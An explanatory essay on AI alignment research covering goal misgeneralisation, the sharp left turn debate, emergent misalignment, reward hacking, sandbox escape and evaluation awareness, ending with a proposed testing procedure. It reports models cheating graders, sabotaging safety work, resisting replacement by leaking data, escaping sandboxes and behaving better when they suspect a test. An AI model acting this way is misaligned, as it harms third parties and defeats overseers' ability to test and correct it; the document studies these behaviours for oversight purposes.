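McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many points with equally low loss, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that supports this. The copies that did well on these sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. More training on the same data would probably not turn one kind into the other.

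The copies choose labels and don't pursue anything, so the experiment shows only that a score can fail to determine which rule a model follows. That is a weaker result than showing the same for a model's aim. The copies also don't divide cleanly between the two rules, since even the best made many mistakes and every copy failed on the passive sentences in the last row.

### An agent that runs past the coin

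Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing aims in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because they trained agents to act in simple video games. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but going for the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

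Even a score from the new levels can overstate how much an agent pursues the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

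In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to collect the key icons at the top of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

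The researchers define "keeps its skill" exactly by comparing two probabilities for the path an agent takes. One assumes that something pursuing a goal produced the path, and the other assumes that a mechanism with no goal did. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability of a goal for an agent that reliably went to the place where its target used to be. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large, complex environments.

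Looking inside the network may not reveal the aim either. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who inferred from this that the agent aimed to reach the wall would expect it to stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

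These failures were consistent across seeds, unlike those of the BERT copies, so repeating the training would not have given a warning. An agent also needs some skill before anyone can see what it is aiming for, since one that dies at the first obstacle reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. A bad aim can therefore stay hidden until the agent's ability jumps.

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. The maze problem was harder to fix, because an agent that had learned to go to the top right corner for cheese kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

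The researchers could fix the problem because they knew what to vary, and because a game agent that fails does no harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that the most central challenge with advanced AI is that developers can't safely and directly test whether they have succeeded. A direct test would give the model a real opportunity to do damage.

### Language models with identical fine-tuning

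Fine-tuning can leave a language model's values undetermined in a similar way. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

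This result differs from the one for BERT because the two models did not have the same training overall. The same examples of good behaviour taught them different values, depending on what each had learned before. A company that looked only at its fine-tuning data could not have told which values it was teaching.

The result also suggests a remedy, which is to train models on the reasons for good behaviour before examples of it. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model running a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The combined training cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another.

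OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result from a similar experiment. Documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected the model's behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect shrank as the situations became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference which kind of document the model had trained on. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, and nobody has shown which of these explains the disagreement. For now, developers can influence how a model extends its training to new situations, but can't rely on that influence when the situations are very different from those in training.

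### The sharp left turn

These experiments don't show whether a model that suddenly becomes much more capable will have good or bad aims. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks they will be bad by default. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail as this happens. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

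His main reason is that training promotes general ability more reliably than alignment. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so very different systems end up with similar general abilities. What a system uses those abilities for is, in his words, "a free parameter", and nothing comparable steers that use towards what the developers want. Greater ability can also undo earlier safety training. A model that has learned to accept being shut down may come to understand that it can't achieve its aims once it is off, and start to resist.

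Soares draws an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants. People later became able to understand reproduction, but they did not make it their overriding aim. They still had the same desires, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separate the idea into three claims:

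1. An AI's abilities will carry over to many domains it was not trained for. Two optional additions are that they will all do so at the same time, and that the change will be sudden.
2. Alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find a solution in time.

They suggest that the change could be sudden if many skills improve steadily while one missing skill holds them all back. For example, a model might be good at planning but know little about its own situation. Once it understands how its developers train and use it, its plans could become much more effective. One member of the group later added that a more widely shared view of AI risk includes the first and third claims and probably a weaker version of the second, but doesn't require the change to be sudden, so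 a gradual change could be dangerous too.

The coin and BERT experiments support an assumption behind the second claim, that a model can keep its skill in a new setting without keeping to the intended rule or aim. Only the setting changed between the ordinary test and the new one, and neither model gained any ability. The experiments therefore give no evidence that general abilities arrive together or suddenly, or that a jump by itself breaks alignment. The CoinRun result is mild evidence against the third claim, since the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it by moving a few coins.

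One plan for surviving a sharp left turn is to find a model with good aims beforehand and rely on it to preserve them. Developers would watch for signs of an approaching jump and restart training if they saw them and the model's aims were bad. A forecast of the jump is of limited use to this plan because it doesn't give the date or show whether the model is aligned. If developers restarted at every warning, they would also discard models with good aims.

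Preserving a system's aims may not be enough, either. The CoinRun agent's aim didn't change when the coin moved. It kept running to the right, which was no longer what its developers wanted.

The order in which new abilities and alignment failures arrive matters as much as the date. If alignment first fails in a model too weak to do much harm, researchers can study the failure and try again. If it first fails after AI systems have become better than people at alignment research, those systems may already have helped to solve the problem. The worst case is a failure in between, when a model can carry out a catastrophic plan using published knowledge but can't do the research that would make it safe. Capability forecasts can help predict whether dangerous or helpful abilities will come first, but not where in that order alignment will fail.

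### Arguments that alignment will keep up

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews Quintin Pope's argument that human evolution is no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the species in that time. Once culture allowed people to pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had been adding it. AI developers don't waste their systems' learning on this scale, so a new model could not produce a similar jump by preserving more of it.

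Pope also rejects the comparison between human desires and an AI's aims. Because each brain learns afresh from the world it grows up in, he compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs. He thinks the difference between them shows little about how one trained model will behave in a new setting. This is a strong objection to using evolution as direct evidence, but it doesn't affect the coin experiment, in which a single trained agent did face a new setting.

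Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. People pass ideas on, but they also judge which ones make sense and build on those, which is how they invented things nobody had taught them. An AI that could do all this by itself would keep creating options its developers had never considered, let alone tested. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave early humans a taste for sweet food and a drive to explore. These drives worked as intended in the world where she tested them, but when she returns after 100,000 years, she finds humans eating ice cream and exploring video games.

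There is also a direct argument, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Pope, that alignment will generalise better than ability. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, is firmly against anyone making a super-plague, though he does not know how to make one. If a model can learn such preferences from people, they will cover actions it cannot yet take, and it can ask when it is unsure. A reader of Byrnes's post adds that language models learn about human values from court cases, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, which contain far more detail than evolution built into people's desires.

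This makes it likely that an able model will understand what people want. Whether it will act on that understanding depends on its aims. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a model tends to correct flaws in its abilities but not in its aims. Suppose training has left a model with the false belief that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations won't agree, which gives it a reason to track down the mistake. Suppose instead that training has left it wanting people to depend on it. Nothing in the world will show the model that this is an error, and it will judge the desire by the values it already has.

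The essay accepts that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended, and would then correct itself. But the trainers would first have to instil that wish. Optimists think ordinary training on human feedback may already instil it, and the argument from self-correction can't show that they are wrong.

Experience with current models has not settled the dispute, partly because each side can discount the other's evidence. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not yet develop their own ideas in an open-ended way to any significant degree, so their good behaviour was not evidence against a sharp left turn. Models have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, but software can check a proof in a way that it cannot check a judgement about ethics or military strategy. If Byrnes's argument holds, bad behaviour by current models is also weak evidence about a sharp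 left turn.

Soares says in advance that models that answer moral questions well would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify those levels but hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so his forecast is hard to score for much the same reason as Pachocki's.

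Pope expects alignment methods to survive most advances in ability, with some ordinary engineering to fix what breaks. Researchers can test this now, as he suggests, by combining an alignment method with an advance and checking whether the method works less well. *Selective Generalization* reports experiments of roughly this kind, in which training to improve a model's abilities could also change its behaviour in unwanted ways. It found a consistent trade-off between ability and alignment, and mixing examples of aligned behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent it. This is evidence, at least for fine-tuning, against the view that advances in ability rarely interfere with alignment. But researchers can measure this trade-off and may be able to reduce it, which makes it a much milder problem than the collapse Soares predicts.

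## Measuring alignment before, during and after a jump

Researchers can track a model's alignment during training much as they track its ability, by giving the same tests to successive checkpoints. They know most about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They can produce this change at will.

### From bad code to bad advice

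Betley and colleagues discovered the effect (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers about one time in five on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code was the same, so the difference must come from what it implied about the assistant writing it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the fine-tuned model could still refuse openly harmful requests, so it had not simply become more obedient.

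In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and correct advice led to none. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

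The fine-tuned models still give acceptable answers most of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so a short list of questions could make the same model look safe or dangerous.

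Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from the model's internal activity as it read each question, before the harmful fine-tuning. Their predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. But they needed scores from already misaligned models to fit the predictor, so the method would not help a developer who had never seen the change happen.

### When behaviour changes during fine-tuning

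In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the harmful examples fell. They tried several learning rate schedules, hoping to find a model that had learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference. Misalignment can still rise abruptly during training, because the loss on a small set of examples sometimes falls very quickly.

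In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for an abrupt change during fine-tuning. They produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. In one experiment they froze the model and trained only a tiny add-on that adds a single direction to the model's internal activity. Partway through fine-tuning, this direction turned sharply over a short period, and they linked the turn to an abrupt change in behaviour. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the parameters, peaked at about the same time.

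A peak in the gradient is easy to record, but it doesn't show what changed in the model's answers. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, developed a method for finding out:

1. Save checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and have each one answer the same prompts many times.
2. At each point in training, compare the answers from just before it with those from just after, using a statistical distance that is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. The distance is largest where behaviour changes fastest.
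3. Write down possible descriptions of the change in plain English, such as "the answer is aligned" or "the answer is wordy", and have another language model judge every answer against each one.
4. Calculate the same distance using only these judgements, and divide it by the distance for the full answers. The result is the share of the total change that the description captures.

Suppose the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the full answers are 0.5 apart. If misaligned answers rise from 5% to 25%, the distance on that judgement is 0.20, so alignment captures 40% of the change. If wordy answers rise from 30% to 35%, wordiness captures 10%. The shares need not add up to 100%, because an answer can be both misaligned and wordy. A small share for alignment would mean that the model had changed mostly in other ways, even if the gradient peak looked dramatic.

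Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed later in training than the gradient peak suggested. A developer who tested only the checkpoint at the peak could therefore conclude too early that nothing was wrong. If the delay were regular, the peak might help predict the change. But gradients also peak for harmless reasons, and a forecaster would have to count those false alarms.

### Models that learn to exploit their rewards

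Reward hacking is more realistic than deliberate training on insecure code, which no sensible company would do to its product. Developers can cause reward hacking by accident when they reward a model for passing tests it can cheat on.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the company's own training. They chose tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on all their measures of misalignment, though they had not trained it on any of those behaviours. In one test, they asked it to work on software for AI safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

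Standard safety training afterwards made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned in some agent tasks. A company that tested only conversation would have missed this. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did making the safety training more varied. When the researchers instead told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that a legitimate reason for the insecure code, in their case a security class, prevented the broader misalignment.

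Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One had a grader that didn't detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which consists of 44 questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. But on more specific tests, the cheating copy became more likely during training to give confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task. Both behaviours became less common in the other copy.

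The two copies practised the same skill, but their behaviour moved in opposite directions because of the grader. A forecast that a model will become good at programming would have been the same for both.

### An internal warning of misalignment

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler components called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added or subtracted each one and found that ten strongly affected the model's behaviour.

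The strongest was a feature they named "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The model had probably learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. Imitating them makes bad advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the imitation and bring in the characters' other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web pages they traced the features to included many stories about villains and domination.

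Wang and colleagues tested whether the feature gives early warning by fine-tuning GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until bad examples made up 25% of the mixture for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature to notice contaminated data that a test of the model's answers would miss.

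This is a different kind of warning from the ones Howe scored. The experiment trained a separate model on each mixture, so nobody knows how many steps, if any, a developer would have within a single run between the rise in the feature and the first misaligned answers. The model trained with 5% bad data never failed the test, so on a strict count the warning was a false alarm. But the test may be too narrow to settle that. The feature also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

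Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that brought it out. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the persona was likely to be one of the biggest changes inside the model. They also ranked the features without the misalignment questions, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. A developer would then have had to work out which of the 100 mattered. After months of post-training on thousands of tasks, the list could be much longer.

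The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on 120 correct health answers cut them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its general behaviour had recovered more fully than its coding, so a developer should also retest for the original fault.

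### Ability up, misbehaviour up or down

Among successive released models, too, greater ability can come with better or worse behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what Anthropic's models do when sabotage of a research task is already under way. Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Anthropic described the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

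In November 2026, by contrast, a newer model behaved better than its predecessor. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks an AI agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model is also better at finding security flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% and used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios.

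The 3.1% probably leaves out some of the times the model left the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks and leaves something useful just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models left the sandbox to get it roughly 20 to 33% of the time, but once outside they misbehaved much less often than their predecessors. A developer could report either the rate of leaving or the rate of misbehavior outside as the "escape" rate, so two models' escape rates are comparable only if both measure the same behavior.

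Behaviour in this test also depends on the instructions and tools around the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having a separate system check its actions before they ran. Such measures reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and may not hold after a customer changes that set-up.

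### When a model suspects a test

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 to behave better, or that the model recognised the test. Shortly before release, AISI ran alignment tests on a version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only consider it, using tools that read their internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how these choices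 differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the 3.1% slightly or a great deal.

A small experiment shows how to get such an estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on two versions of a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The versions were identical except that one prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark.

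| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts than its predecessor even without the line, which suggests a real improvement. But it was the first model peralice had seen whose cheating depended on being told about the test. If its behaviour elsewhere were equally sensitive, tests it could easily recognise as tests would understate its misbehaviour by a factor of about five. That wouldn't fully explain the difference between 39% and 3.1%, though the two experiments measured different behaviour. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task.

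A model may also behave worse because it thinks a situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

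Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could do the same damage once deployed. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects it is being tested, because a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well if it expected the test to decide its future.

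According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The question may get harder to answer, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

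### A testing procedure

The invented company expects its model to become good at finding software flaws and wants to know whether the model will report or exploit them. The company could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the tests before the jump.** The company writes its scenarios, scoring rules and limits in January. A model that can't find flaws has nothing to exploit, so some scenarios should hand it a flaw that somebody else has already found. The company can then measure restraint before the ability arrives and compare the result with July's. It should include conversation, agent tasks and specific tests for deception, since the cheating copy of o3-mini passed a general test perfectly.

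2. **Space the checkpoints more closely than the lead time.** If a warning comes *L* steps before the jump and checkpoints are *s* steps apart, the first checkpoint to show the warning leaves between *L* − *s* and *L* steps. A company that needs *r* steps to run its tests and respond should keep *s* no larger than *L* − *r*. With the shortest delay in Howe's original range, 825 steps, and a response time of 600, checkpoints should be at most 225 steps apart. The company has no known lead time for software flaws, so it should save checkpoints as often as it can afford. If behaviour changes between June and July, it can test a checkpoint halfway between, then halve the interval again until it finds where the change began.

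3. **Keep testing after the first sign of change.** Arnold and Lörch's result means that a clean test at the gradient peak is not enough. The company should also check that the answers are coherent. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could become incoherent and misaligned together within five to ten steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data, and a mixture of the two is easy to misread.

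4. **Repeat everything after each stage of post-training.** The stage need not involve harmful data. Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safety training that already misbehaved on a few topics, and harmless human-written examples made this up to three times as common. A clean result for the base model, or for the model before its last round of reinforcement learning, doesn't carry over to the product.

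5. **Measure the effect of suspicion.** The company should run matched versions of each scenario, with and without signs that it is a test, and publish both rates. It should count bad behaviour whatever reason the model gives.

6. **Widen access in stages.** Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. The company should therefore keep the model on limited, closely logged work for longer than its formal tests take.

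Even a test result with no failures has limits, which the company should publish with it. If the July model exploits no flaws in 1,000 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 incidents in a million similar jobs. The calculation also assumes that real jobs resemble the scenarios. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour, and the company's tests did not prepare it for what happened at AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

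The people or programs checking the results can also miss misbehaviour. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detector may miss some attempts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had got into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. It later found a fourth in transcripts with internet access that the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

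In July, the company could then write that its model exploited none of the flaws it met in 1,000 scenarios, but considered that it might be in a test in 960 of them. It could add that nobody has yet tested the version with August's reinforcement learning. Only the other 40 scenarios would show how the model behaves when it hasn't considered that it might be in a test. Even if those 40 were a fair sample, finding no exploitation in any of them would be compatible with a true exploitation rate of about 7%.
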